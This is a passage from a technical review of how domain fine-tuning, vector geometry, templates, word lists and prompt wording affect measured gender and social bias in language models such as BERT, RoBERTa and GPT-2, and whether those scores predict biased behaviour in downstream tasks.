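Here $x$ is a word's vector, $\mu$ is the average vector and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the vectors vary in each direction. For models such as BERT, they estimated $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from up to 100,000 sentences of Wikipedia. They then ran ten WEAT tests on each of the seven models, with and without whitening.

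Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. BERT's scores on all three race tests stopped being significant. GPT-2's score for mathematics and arts went from −0.58 to 0.69, and its score for science and arts from −0.54 to 0.81. A change in how researchers treat the vectors can therefore reverse the direction of a gender association without any training.

The whitened scores are probably more accurate for GPT-2. Whitening changed its score for instruments and weapons from −0.87, which would mean that weapons are more pleasant than instruments, to 1.05. It also brought GPT-2's cosine similarities much closer to people's judgements of word similarity, raising the rank correlation on one set of word pairs from 0.26 to 0.62. German BERT's failure to link flowers with pleasant words in the peer-review study could have a similar geometric cause.

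Whitening does not always help. It improved the agreement between BERT's scores and human judgments for pairs of words but reduced it for pairs of sentences, from 0.63 to 0.58. How tightly a model's vectors are packed is also a poor guide to how much its scores will change. RoBERTa's vectors are more tightly packed than BERT's, but only one of its ten results changed significance, compared with five of BERT's.

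#### How fine-tuning changes the geometry

Fine-tuning can make the cone much wider. Two of the seven models in the whitening study were versions of BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned with SimCSE, a method that spreads sentence vectors apart. The average cosine was 0.95 in the original RoBERTa and 0.48 in the fine-tuned version. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, compared BERT and RoBERTa before and after training them to judge how similar two sentences are. They measured how evenly the vectors spread out:

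$$I=\frac{\min_u F(u)}{\max_u F(u)},\qquad F(u)=\sum_i e^{u\cdot w_i}$$

The $w_i$ are the word vectors, and $u$ runs through the main directions in which they vary. A value of 1 means a perfectly even spread. Fine-tuning raised BERT's value several hundredfold, from 0.000011 to 0.0041, but its word vectors were still spread extremely unevenly.

Fine-tuning also increased the number of dominant directions. After Rajaee and Pilehvar removed the 12 strongest, pretrained BERT reached a value of 0.59, but fine-tuned BERT reached only 0.22. Removing these directions improved the pretrained model's similarity judgements and made the fine-tuned model's slightly worse, so fine-tuning had apparently moved useful information into them. A correction that removes mostly noise from the pretrained model could therefore remove part of what the fine-tuned model has learned.

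They also found that pretrained vectors cluster by word frequency, and that fine-tuning largely removed these clusters. This could affect tests that use names. If one group's names are rarer in the pretraining text, part of the original difference between the groups may come from frequency, and fine-tuning could shrink that part without changing the association.

Fine-tuning can make the vectors more or less evenly spread, and the direction seems to depend on the task. *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Few-shot Intent Detection* (2022) reports that when BERT was trained to sort users' requests by purpose, the vectors became less evenly spread on every dataset tested.

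None of this was domain fine-tuning. The closest evidence on that comes from Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025), in *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*. They trained BERT further on seven corpora, from 56,000 words of short questions to 100 million words of online comments. They then examined the vectors in eight ways, using different layers and either the start marker or an average over all word pieces. Further training generally made clusters of similar texts slightly less compact and less distinct, especially when it lasted longer. The researchers did not measure anisotropy or social bias.

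Their results also suggest that the start marker may be unusually sensitive to domain fine-tuning. They trained simple classifiers on small numbers of labelled film reviews to measure how much information the vectors held about whether a review was positive. After 20 passes through the film-review corpus, average accuracy rose from 78.5% to 88.0% with BERT's start-marker vectors and from 81.4% to 86.7% with averaged vectors. BERT's original training included a second task, relying on the start marker, that the further training omitted, which may be why the marker's vector changed more. A SEAT score based on the start marker could therefore shift further than one based on the words themselves.

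Researchers can check for geometric effects by computing the average cosine of random word pairs in both models, then repeating the bias test after whitening each model's vectors with the same reference text. A shift that appears with and without whitening is unlikely to come only from the cone. Rajaee and Pilehvar point out that the average cosine can be zero even when the vectors are unevenly spread, so it is not a sufficient check by itself. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting both the original and whitened scores.

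### Layers, templates and word lists

Two versions of a test can give unrelated results even with the same model and formula. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) drew 20 random sets of professions and scored each set with several versions of SEAT. If the versions measured the same bias, they would rank the sets in about the same order.

The first comparison used templates with almost no content, such as "This is the ___". With the start marker's vector, scores from the eight templates taken from May and colleagues had an average correlation of 0.28. "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" contain the same words, but their scores had a correlation of −0.07. With the test word's own vector, the average rose to 0.67, but "There is the ___" and "The ___ is here" still had a correlation of only 0.06.

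Next they compared ways of choosing the vector. Scores from the original SEAT method, which uses the start marker in a template, had correlations of −0.19 to 0.06 with all the others. The four methods based on the word itself agreed much better with each other, with correlations from 0.64 to 0.92. The original method therefore cannot stand in for the others. With only 20 sets, though, a correlation weaker than about 0.44 could be chance, so the negative values do not show that two methods measure opposite things.

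The measured change can also depend on which layers a study examines. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) found that classifiers could extract relatively little gender information from the middle layers of BERT and RoBERTa, and most from the final layer. Earlier research that Rajaee and Pilehvar summarise found that fine-tuning mostly changes the upper layers. A study could therefore miss a change if it uses only the early layers, or mistake a change in the upper layers for one in the whole model if it uses only the final layer.

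#### Prompt wording in newer models

Newer models' bias scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. *BiAxisBias* (2026) tested five equivalent wordings on eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each model's score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points across wordings. Part of this variation was random. Using three different wordings changed the outcome for 10.5% of items on average, but sending the same prompt three times also changed it for 6.3%.

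In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), one model's English bias score ranged from 0.26 to 0.48 across three wordings of the prompt, but the direction of the bias never changed. A drop of 0.1 after fine-tuning would therefore not be convincing evidence of reduced bias if the prompt had changed too. Some rewordings also change the question. *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026) found correlations of only 0.18 to 0.47 between three versions of a test, but one version was about how many people hold a view, another about how common the view is in public discussion, and the third about how far people endorse it.

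Refusals can also distort the comparison. In one setting, GPT-6 Luna refused to answer 10% of questions about people's intelligence, but 61% when *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reversed the rating scale in the prompt. Fine-tuning can change how often a model refuses, so a study of a chat model should report refusals separately from the bias in the remaining answers.

To check whether a score change depends on wording, researchers can run several templates or prompts on both the original and fine-tuned models, compute the change for each one, and report how many changes have the same sign. Averaging the scores across templates first would hide any disagreement.

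#### Words split into pieces

If a tokenizer splits a name into pieces, the name's vector depends on pieces that also occur in other words. Training on text that contains those words can change the vector even if the text never mentions the name. If one group's names are rarer and split more often than another's, such changes will affect the two groups differently.

The log-probability score has a stricter limit, because the standard version fills one blank with one piece. Tokpo and colleagues therefore kept only single-piece words, which left some odd lists. Their male words include "lion", "deer" and "governor", and "maid" appears among both the female words and the words for female stereotypes. Training on court opinions would probably change the contexts in which a model predicts "governor" without changing what it associates with men. Researchers can check whether a shift in the score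 depends on any one word by leaving out each word in turn.

Direct gender bias, the measure that Babaeianjelodar and colleagues used, can also depend on just a few words. When Schröder and colleagues computed its gender direction for BERT from 25 word pairs, the result mostly reflected two of them and differed greatly from the directions of the other 23. If fine-tuning changes which pairs dominate, the gender direction can move and change the score even if the vectors for the professions stay the same. Comparing the gender direction with each pair's direction before and after training would show whether this had happened.

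#### Words missing from the domain text

The vectors for test words can change even when the domain text never contains those words. When BERT learns to make a hidden word more probable, it makes the rest of its vocabulary less probable. Because it uses the same table of vectors to read words and to predict them, this also changes how it reads words that are absent from the text. Training also changes the layers that process every word. These changes may partly explain why scores moved after training on the German student reviews.

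Researchers can test whether a shift comes from the contexts of the test words by counting how often each word occurs in the corpus and comparing how much frequent and absent words move. If names that never occur move as much as common ones, the contexts of those names cannot explain the shift. The shift could still reflect how the text describes men and women using words outside the test.

### How far bias measures agree

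A second kind of measure guards against the weaknesses of the first if both respond to the same bias. Delobelle and colleagues compared several measures on four versions of BERT and on RoBERTa. SEAT correlated at 0.81 with a variant that uses the test word's own vector, at 0.50 with CrowS-Pairs and at −0.38 with the log-probability score. CrowS-Pairs and the log-probability score correlated at 0.03, although both use the model's predictions.

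With five models, a correlation has to be above about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so most of these figures are compatible with either agreement or disagreement between the measures. The figures also describe differences between models, and two measures could rank five models differently but still change in the same way when one of those models is trained on new text.

Tokpo and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they compared models with versions altered to reduce gender bias. They tried three methods on the large versions of BERT and ALBERT:

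- Context-debias retrains the model so that the vectors of words such as "nurse" are at right angles to those of gendered words.
- Sent-debias, the method of Liang and colleagues, removes the main gender directions from the model's output vectors.
- Counterfactual data augmentation ("swapped text" in the table) adds gender-swapped versions of the training examples to the training text.

The table shows the SEAT effect size and the average size of the log-probability score, both of which should be low. The last column shows how often a trained classifier matched a word such as "nurse" or "engineer" with its stereotypical gender.

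| Model | SEAT $d$ | Log-probability score | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 1.68 | 1.30 | 78% |
| BERT, Context-debias | 0.26 | 1.65 | 62% |
| BERT, Sent-debias | 1.68 | 0.51 | 76% |
| BERT, swapped text | 1.15 | 0.41 | 75% |
| ALBERT | 1.72 | 0.87 | 83% |
| ALBERT, Context-debias | 0.24 | 1.34 | 63% |
| ALBERT, Sent-debias | 1.72 | 0.19 | 82% |
| ALBERT, swapped text | 1.17 | 0.65 | 63% |

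Context-debias brought the SEAT score close to zero in both models but raised the log-probability score. Sent-debias lowered the log-probability score but left the reported SEAT score practically unchanged, although the text says it made SEAT worse. A paper that used only one of these measures could have declared either method a success or a failure, depending on the measure.

Tokpo and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to how Sent-debias works. The method changes the vectors BERT uses to predict "he" or "she", so the two words become harder to tell apart in any blank. The log-probability score therefore falls even if the model's inner layers still link engineers with men.

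### Associations that a classifier can still recover

The classifier in the table is a probe, a simple model trained to extract information from another model's vectors. Tokpo and colleagues trained theirs on the vectors of words that are female or male by definition, such as "mother" and "father". They applied it to stereotyped words in sentences that contained no gendered words.

Sent-debias is the clearest case of a method hiding the association. It cut the probe's average confidence from 0.20 to 0.02 in BERT and from 0.33 to 0.02 in ALBERT, where 0 means the probe gives both genders equal probability, but the probe's accuracy barely changed. The differences between the word vectors became tiny but kept the same directions, and another classifier trained on those vectors could magnify them again.

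The accuracy figures need some caution. Tokpo and colleagues treat 50% as the ideal, but the list of male stereotypes is longer than the female one, so a probe that usually answers "male" might score above 50% without any knowledge of stereotypes. To check for this, they regrouped the words at random 100 times, and they report p-values as small as 10⁻⁹⁵. Those values come from testing whether the average random accuracy differs from the observed one, and they get smaller as more regroupings are included. The share of random groupings that scored at least as high as the real one would be more informative.

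Zakizadeh and Pilehvar used a method that also takes account of how easily a classifier learns. They gave it the vectors of biographies in blocks and asked it to predict each person's gender:

1. Record the labels for the first block without any prediction, at a cost of one bit per person.
2. Train the classifier on the labels so far.
3. Use its predictions to compress the labels in the next block. Confident, correct predictions make them shorter.
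4. Repeat until all the labels are compressed, then compare their total length with the length at one bit each.

A score of 20 means the compressed labels take up a twentieth of their original size. (The paper gives the inverse formula, but only this reading fits the results.) The large BERT model scored 23.1. A version trained on gender-swapped text from the start scored 12.0, and one trained on swapped text only later scored 20.3. By this measure, adding swapped text in later training removed much less gender information than using it throughout.

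Gender is very easy to recover even at a score of 12, partly because biographies usually contain "he" or "she" and a model needs to encode what those words mean. This kind of probe measures how well a model encodes gender, which is broader than whether it stereotypes people.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar trained the smaller BERT further with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The model then showed less bias on all three benchmarks they used but more on the probe, where its score rose from 23.5 to 24.6. Both changes were small, however. The improvement on CrowS-Pairs, from 58.0 to 57.3, amounts to two of the 262 gender pairs, and the probe score rose by only 5%. Without repeated runs, this is weak evidence that training had hidden the bias.

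Fine-tuning can also remove gender information. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar fine-tuned three models to predict people's occupations from their biographies, recoverable gender information fell substantially, especially in the final layers. It was often lower than in models trained on the same task from random weights. The models were fine-tuned on a labelled task, so it is unclear whether training on unlabelled hospital notes or court opinions would have the same effect.

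To check for hidden associations after domain fine-tuning, researchers can train a new probe on each model's vectors and test it on words it has not seen. They should repeat this with shuffled labels to see how well a probe does by chance. If the bias score falls but the probe does just as well, the association probably still exists. This would not show that the model uses it, because a probe can extract information that does not affect the model's predictions.

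### When a real change is the better explanation

These problems don't make every shift an artefact. In the whitening study, 48 of the 70 results kept their significance status after the correction. The link between male names and career words hardly changed in the fixed word vectors, falling from 1.72 to 1.63 in GloVe, for example.

A shift in score is less likely to be an artefact if researchers can predict it. When Zheng and colleagues edited Wikipedia text, the targeted group's score nearly always moved as predicted, while other groups' scores showed no consistent direction. A general change in geometry or fluency would not be expected to depend on which group the edits targeted. Repeating an experiment with several seeds, as Sellam and colleagues did with their 25 models, also rules out a lucky training run.

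Agreement between different kinds of measures is further evidence that the association itself changed, because each measure has its own weaknesses. A narrower spread can raise the effect size but is not used to calculate the log-probability score. A general preference for "she" can distort predictions without changing the cosines in the same way. In the experiments by Tokpo and colleagues, training on gender-swapped text was the only method that lowered SEAT, the log-probability score and the probe's accuracy in both models. A real reduction in gender associations is a simpler explanation than three separate artefacts, although the probe's accuracy in BERT fell by only three points.

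The one exception in their results is the log-probability test run in reverse, which measures how much a gendered word changes the probability of a stereotyped one. For ALBERT trained on swapped text, this score rose from 0.45 to 0.77. The measures also share many test words, so their agreement is less independent than it would be with separate lists.

Training can change one association and leave another alone, so disagreement between measures does not prove an artefact either. For example, the career test used by Hall Maudslay and colleagues might have looked unreliable if they had swapped only gendered words and not first names.

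## Whether the shift shows in what the model does

A hospital that trains BERT further on its notes will usually fine-tune it again on a labelled task, such as predicting a diagnosis. An association that researchers measure between these two rounds of training may persist through the second, weaken, or have little effect on predictions compared with what the model learns from the labels.

Few studies of domain fine-tuning measure both association bias and unequal treatment. Feng and colleagues did, and found that training on partisan text changed RoBERTa's accuracy at detecting hate speech against different groups by one or two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues counted gaps between groups in clinical prediction, but only for the adapted model. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that alter a pretrained model in some other way and then fine-tune it on a task.

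### The bias transfer hypothesis

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on two tasks to test what they call the bias transfer hypothesis, the theory that stereotypes a model learns in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on specific tasks after fine-tuning.

In the first, a classifier reads an online biography and predicts which of 28 occupations the person has. The dataset has over 400,000 biographies, with the pronouns removed. The bias for an occupation is the classifier's recall for people whose biographies used "she", divided by its recall for people whose biographies used "he". The classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she".

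In the second task, a classifier labels comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or harmless. The dataset has just under 130,000 comments, and the study looked at 50 identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim". The bias for a term is the share of harmless comments containing it that the classifier wrongly flags, divided by the share for all harmless comments. (The paper's printed formula swaps toxic and harmless comments, but its text describes this version.)

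Steed and colleagues also measured associations in RoBERTa before fine-tuning. For occupations, they used the log-probability score for "she" minus the score for "he". For identity terms, they had RoBERTa fill the blank in sentences such as "Muslim people are ___", and a second model rated how negative the 20 most likely words were.

They then changed either the model or the fine-tuning data:

- They replaced the pretrained weights with random ones, so that the model learned only from the task.
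- They added random noise to the word vectors.
- They applied Sent-debias, the method of Liang and colleagues, at up to 50 times its normal strength.
- They balanced "she" and "he" biographies within each occupation, or deleted comments that mentioned the identity terms.

The table shows how closely each altered classifier's biases correlated with the unaltered classifier's across occupations or identity terms. A correlation near 1 means that the same occupations or terms fared badly with both.

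| Change | Occupations | Toxicity |
|---|---:|---:|
| No pretraining | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Uniform noise | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Sent-debias, 50 times normal strength | 0.96 | – |
| Balanced biographies | 0.94 | – |
| No toxic comments with identity terms | – | 0.99 |
| No comments with identity terms | – | 0.93 |
| No comments with identity terms, no pretraining | – | 0.09 |

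After Sent-debias, the log-probability scores fell as intended, but the gaps stayed about the same size, including the one for surgeons. A correlation alone would not show this, because it would stay at 1 even if every gap halved.

The Sent-debias result would be weak evidence by itself, because Tokpo and colleagues found that the method shrinks gender differences in the vectors without removing them. The occupation classifier with no pretraining gives stronger evidence. It learned its associations only from the biographies, yet it treated the 28 occupations in nearly the same way as the pretrained version, though with lower accuracy (80.4% compared with 86.3%). The biographies alone are therefore enough to produce most of the pattern.

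The toxicity results are less clear. Without pretraining, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 67.4% and the median bias fell modestly, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink. Deleting every comment with an identity term barely changed the pattern of bias in the pretrained model, but removed it in the model without pretraining. Where the task data contained nothing about a group, the bias must have come from pretraining. Pretraining and task data can each produce a bias without the other, which would explain why changing only one often had little effect.

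### What the fine-tuning data explain

Steed and colleagues used a regression to compare the two sources. For occupations, it was

$$\log\frac{\text{recall}_{y,\text{she}}}{\text{recall}_{y,\text{he}}}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{PRB}_{m,y,s}+\beta_2\,\pi_y+f_s+c_m$$

PRB is the log-probability score for occupation $y$ in template $s$ and model version $m$, and $\pi_y$ is the share of that occupation's biographies in the fine-tuning data that use "she". The last two terms give each template and each model version its own baseline. If the pretrained model's associations mainly determined the outcome, $\beta_1$ should be larger than $\beta_2$.

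Across the pretrained versions, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of "she" biographies went with a 6.5% rise in the recall ratio. Lowering the log-probability score by 0.3, about the change for nurses after Sent-debias, went with a much smaller rise of 0.5%. In the matching regression for toxicity, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of a term's mentions that were toxic went with a 6.3% rise in false positives, and a rise of 0.1 (one standard deviation) in the negativity of RoBERTa's completions went with a 3.7% rise.

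The appendix gives results for the unaltered RoBERTa with and without the measure of the fine-tuning data:

| | Occupations | Toxicity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Association coefficient, without data measure | 0.043 | 0.569 |
| Association coefficient, with data measure | −0.068 | 0.568 |
| Variation explained, without data measure | 3% | 7% |
| Variation explained, with data measure | 50% | 29% |

In both tasks, the fine-tuning data explain more of the variation than the pretrained model's score does. Steed and colleagues also conclude that the data explain most of the correlation between the score and the later bias. That fits the occupation results, where the small positive coefficient turned negative once the regression included the data, but not the main toxicity results, where the coefficient stayed the same. With a different association measure for the identity terms, the coefficient fell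 from 0.40 to 0.29 and was no longer significant, so the toxicity result depends partly on the measure.

The standard errors are also probably too small, because the 140 occupation rows in the regression on the unaltered model contain only 28 recall ratios, each repeated for five templates.

The share of "she" biographies predicted the recall ratio well, but a regression cannot show that changing the data would change the bias, and balancing the biographies barely changed the ratios. Steed and colleagues explain that the share is only a proxy for how the biographies describe people. Deleting some of the men's biographies evens out the numbers but does not change the words the remaining ones use to describe men and women.

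### The same design with BERT

In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) at Wells Fargo repeated most of this design with BERT. They again found that changing the model before fine-tuning made little difference to the classifiers' biases, and that the fine-tuning data had the larger regression coefficient.

This evidence is only partly independent. A different team got a similar result from a different model, which makes a coding error or a peculiarity of RoBERTa less likely. But Baksi and colleagues used the same two datasets, the same measures and nearly the same regression, and printed the same reversed formula for false positives. If the log-probability score is a poor measure of the associations that matter for recognising surgeons, both studies have that problem.

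In their new experiment, they searched BERT's vectors for common words close to "he" or "she", checked the list by hand and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. After fine-tuning on the edited biographies, the pretrained model's bias fell for every occupation. This supports the explanation that the gaps depend on wording and not just on the number of men and women. But the paper does not discuss whether the deletions made the classifier less accurate, and a classifier with less information might have smaller gaps because it recognises everyone less well.

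The experiments do not support the abstract's general claim that slight changes to how often words occur together in the fine-tuning data significantly affect bias. Balancing the biographies had no visible effect, and deleting comments with identity terms helped only without pretraining.

### Model size and pretraining text

An association score can also rise while the gaps in a task shrink. In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) pretrained BERT from scratch in four sizes, from 11 to 110 million weights. They trained each size on Wikipedia, on a large web crawl, and on both, which gave 12 models. Three of them had also worked on the study by Steed and colleagues, which used the same association measures.

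As models grew, their associations between gender and occupations strengthened slightly if they were pretrained on Wikipedia but seemed to weaken if they were pretrained on the web crawl. Completions about identity groups generally became more negative with model size, and they were most negative after training on the web crawl. Likewise, Ali and colleagues found that sentences about nearly all the groups were more negative in the crawl than on Wikipedia.

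After fine-tuning to detect toxic sentences, the larger models had lower false-positive rates, and their rates varied less between groups, regardless of which text the models had been trained on. A developer who chose the model whose completions were least negative could therefore have ended up with the classifier that most often flagged harmless sentences as toxic.

However, size affects accuracy as well as associations, and a classifier that makes fewer mistakes has less room for gaps between groups. The experiment shows that the two kinds of measure can diverge, but not what would happen if associations changed while accuracy stayed the same. Each combination also had only one model, pretrained for just 8,000 steps.

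"Gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual" often had unusually high false-positive rates, regardless of model size or pretraining text. Ali and colleagues suggest this is because these terms appear too often in the toxic sentences used for fine-tuning. But they describe a dataset made by filling toxic and harmless templates with the 50 identity terms. If every term fills the same templates, none should be more common in the toxic sentences than the others, so pretraining is the more likely cause.

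### When reducing bias early did carry over

Other experiments showed that reducing bias before the final fine-tuning can help. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa on one labelled task with a method to reduce bias. They then discarded the classifier's final layer and fine-tuned the rest of the model on a second dataset without bias reduction.

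For hate speech, the method discourages the classifier from relying on words such as "muslim". Training minimises

$$\ell+\alpha\sum_{w}\phi(w,x)^2$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary prediction error on text $x$, and $\phi(w,x)$ is how much removing the group word $w$ changes the prediction. $\alpha$ controls how heavily this reliance on $w$ counts. The dialect and gender results below come from the kind of training that Zhang and colleagues used to hide patients' gender from a second network.

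Jin and colleagues included a control model trained on both datasets without bias reduction at either stage. The table compares it with a model trained only on the second dataset and with one that had bias reduction in the first stage.

| Measure on the second task | Second task only | Both tasks, ordinary | Both tasks, bias reduced first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False-positive gaps, posts from Gab (lower is better) | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
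| False-positive gaps, posts from Stormfront (lower is better) | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Harmless news sentences passed, Gab (%) | 72.1 | 66.7 | 75.3 |
| Harmless news sentences passed, Stormfront (%) | 73.1 | 77.0 | 81.2 |
| Tweets in African American English passed (%) | 78.8 | 79.0 | 81.2 |
| Accuracy gap on gender stereotypes, pronoun task (lower is better) | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

Judging by the control, most of the drop in false-positive gaps in the first two rows came from the additional training, and the further drop from bias reduction is no larger than the variation between runs. The evidence for an effect of bias reduction is better for Stormfront's news sentences and for the tweets, where it added 4.2 and 2.3 points to the drop and the variation between runs was smaller. Accuracy on the second task held up in all these cases.

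The exception was the pronoun task, which followed training on occupations from biographies. The extra training widened the gap, and bias reduction reversed only part of the increase. Results were also less reliable when bias reduction targeted several kinds of bias at once in one model.

These results are compatible with the bias transfer study because the two groups changed different things. Jin and colleagues taught the model not to rely on group words when labelling text, then mostly gave it a similar labelling task. Steed and colleagues altered the model's general associations, then gave it a task it had not yet learned. Steed and colleagues regard the earlier result as consistent with theirs, since both suggest that fine-tuning can partly overwrite a model's earlier learning. Jin and colleagues did not measure association scores, so their study is no evidence that a lower WEAT or log-probability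 score predicts fairer treatment.

### Relearning bias during fine-tuning

In *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024) trained BERT and RoBERTa for 150 passes on news commentary with balanced gender words, a form of counterfactual substitution, and then fine-tuned them on three tasks. They measured bias at both stages.

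The debiased BERT's StereoSet score rose from 53.2 to between 54.5 and 54.9 after fine-tuning, depending on the task, so the model had relearned some of the stereotypes. Liu and colleagues conclude that the debiased model's score is an approximate lower bound for the fine-tuned model's score whenever the task data are biased. They base this partly on runs with 100 to 10,000 examples, in which the score changed least with the smallest datasets. One would expect the same of any property of the model, because training on 100 examples barely changes the weights.

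Their scores for bias in the tasks themselves are more informative:

| Model and task | Accuracy, ordinary start | Accuracy, debiased start | Bias, ordinary start | Bias, debiased start |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT, entailment | 0.795 | 0.751 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| BERT, sentence similarity | 0.507 | 0.473 | 0.197 | 0.184 |
| BERT, occupations | 0.722 | 0.668 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 0.859 | 0.774 | 0.021 | 0.015 |
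| RoBERTa, sentence similarity | 0.578 | 0.518 | 0.330 | 0.314 |
| RoBERTa, occupations | 0.691 | 0.647 | 0.030 | 0.018 |

Starting from the debiased model lowered the bias score in all six comparisons, although two of the reductions for BERT are small. It also lowered accuracy in all six, by three to nine percentage points, so some of the reduction in bias could be a side effect of a worse model. That is probably not the whole explanation, because with 25 passes of debiasing instead of 150, BERT regained most of its accuracy on occupations (0.708) and kept about half of the bias reduction (a bias score of 0.015).

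The occupation task uses the same collection of biographies as the bias transfer study, which found almost no benefit from debiasing. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues retrained the whole model, while Steed and colleagues subtracted a direction from its vectors. Another possible reason is that Steed and colleagues fine-tuned on about 320,000 biographies, compared with 20,000 for Liu and colleagues, so the Steed model had far more opportunity to learn the patterns in the biographies. Neither study tested this directly, but if the amount of data is the reason, associations from domain fine-tuning should matter most to organisations with little labelled data.

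Liu and colleagues attribute the relearning to forgetting. Debiasing weakens the contribution of certain attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words to each other, and fine-tuning then shifts them again. When the researchers penalised changes to the successfully debiased heads during fine-tuning, the task bias score fell further in all six cases, and accuracy also fell further in five.

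### Students who wrote with a biased model

In a 2023 study, Wambsganss and colleagues tested whether the shift also shows in what people write with a model's help. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and GPT-3 on 11,925 German student reviews, an extended version of their earlier corpus, and built each model into a version of a writing tool. A third version used GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning. The tool suggested three options for the next sentence, which the writer could accept or reject.

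Of the study's 231 students, 179 took part online. They all reviewed the same business plan for ski instruction, with suggestions from one of the three models or with none. The other 52 were in a university class, where a simpler program gave them advice on features such as sentence length.

To measure gender bias in the reviews, Wambsganss and colleagues compared how often each word $w$ occurred within ten words of male and female terms:

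$$\text{bias}(w)=\log\frac{P(w\mid\text{male terms})}{P(w\mid\text{female terms})}$$

They then averaged the scores for each review. A positive average means that words tended to occur near male terms.

| Source of suggestions | Reviews | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simpler program (classroom) | 310 | −0.024 | 0.275 |
| None | 40 | 0.065 | 0.487 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 50 | −0.099 | 0.486 |
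| Fine-tuned GPT-3 | 44 | 0.115 | 0.570 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45 | −0.058 | 0.592 |

None of the differences between the four online groups was significant; the smallest p-value was 0.075, for GPT-2 against GPT-3. The suggestions also showed no significant bias, although the fine-tuned GPT-2 had a large WEAT effect size, 1.57, on the test of male and female names with career and family words. Wambsganss and colleagues conclude that the model's bias did not carry over into the students' writing.

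The result fits the view that a strong association can have no visible effect on a task that does not involve it. A review of a ski school seldom needs to link men or women with careers. Wambsganss and colleagues acknowledge that the task was neutral and that a medical case might have given a different result, because German job titles are gendered. Since the suggestions were apparently unbiased, the experiment could not test whether biased suggestions influence readers.

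The study could also have missed a moderate effect. With these group sizes and standard deviations, a comparison between the GPT-2 and no-suggestion groups would need a true difference of about 0.29 to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. If the logarithm is natural, a difference of that size would make the typical word a third more likely near male terms relative to female ones. Opposite associations can also cancel out in the average. A review that linked careers with men and families with women could score zero, even though the WEAT test had found this stereotype in GPT-2.

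It is uncertain how biased the model was in the first place. SEAT gave an effect size of only 0.02 for the same names and attributes in the same GPT-2, so association measures disagree here too. GPT-2 was also not tested before fine-tuning, so the 1.57 cannot be attributed to the student reviews.

### Prompting a model without retraining it

Many people now adapt a model by writing instructions or examples into the prompt. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found that a model's own bias was closely related to its bias after prompting. They tested Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion).

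Sivakumar and colleagues tested the models on 3,160 sentences from WinoBias, each with two occupations and a pronoun that refers to one of them. The grammar of half the sentences leaves open which one. For each of 40 occupations, the bias is how much more often the model picks it when the pronoun is male than when it is female. They first calculated this from the model's next-word probabilities, then measured it again by asking the model multiple-choice questions, either directly or after three worked examples. The biases from the probabilities and from the questions had a correlation of at least 0.94 across occupations for every model.

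The size of the bias varied more than its pattern. The table shows the average absolute bias, in percentage points, for three of the models.

| Model | Next-word probabilities | Question alone | Question with examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 36.9 | 27.8 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| Falcon, 40 billion | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 |

In the larger Llama, the question format halved the bias even though the occupations kept nearly the same order. In the smaller Llama, the bias on sentences with only one correct answer fell from 27.7 to 7.3. A high correlation therefore means that the same occupations are linked to the same stereotypes, but people may encounter those stereotypes much less often. Correlations were lower for some other characteristics in a question-answering test, down to 0.42 for nationality.

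The result from Sivakumar and colleagues need not contradict the bias transfer study, although they present it as a correction to the idea that bias does not transfer. Fine-tuning on 320,000 biographies changes the model's weights and gives it a new source of associations. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so the model's existing association between nurses and women remains. Sivakumar and colleagues' 2025 study also used the same sentences, occupations and measure on both sides of the comparison, whereas Steed and colleagues compared pronoun probabilities with recall on biographies.

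Matching the measure may matter as much as keeping the weights fixed. Sivakumar and colleagues also compared Mistral and Falcon before and after instruction tuning, which changes the weights by training a model on example questions and good answers. The correlations were still 0.99 and 0.98. Such general training may leave occupational stereotypes mostly in place, while a large labelled dataset about occupations replaces them.

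A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed. When the prompt began with statements that reversed the usual stereotypes, such as "all flutists are men, and all drummers are women", the correlation became −0.62 for the smaller Llama but stayed at 0.87 for Falcon. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about cause, and they did not lower a model's own bias through training and then prompt it again. That experiment would come closer to showing whether a change in association scores affects what users see when a hospital or law firm prompts its adapted model.
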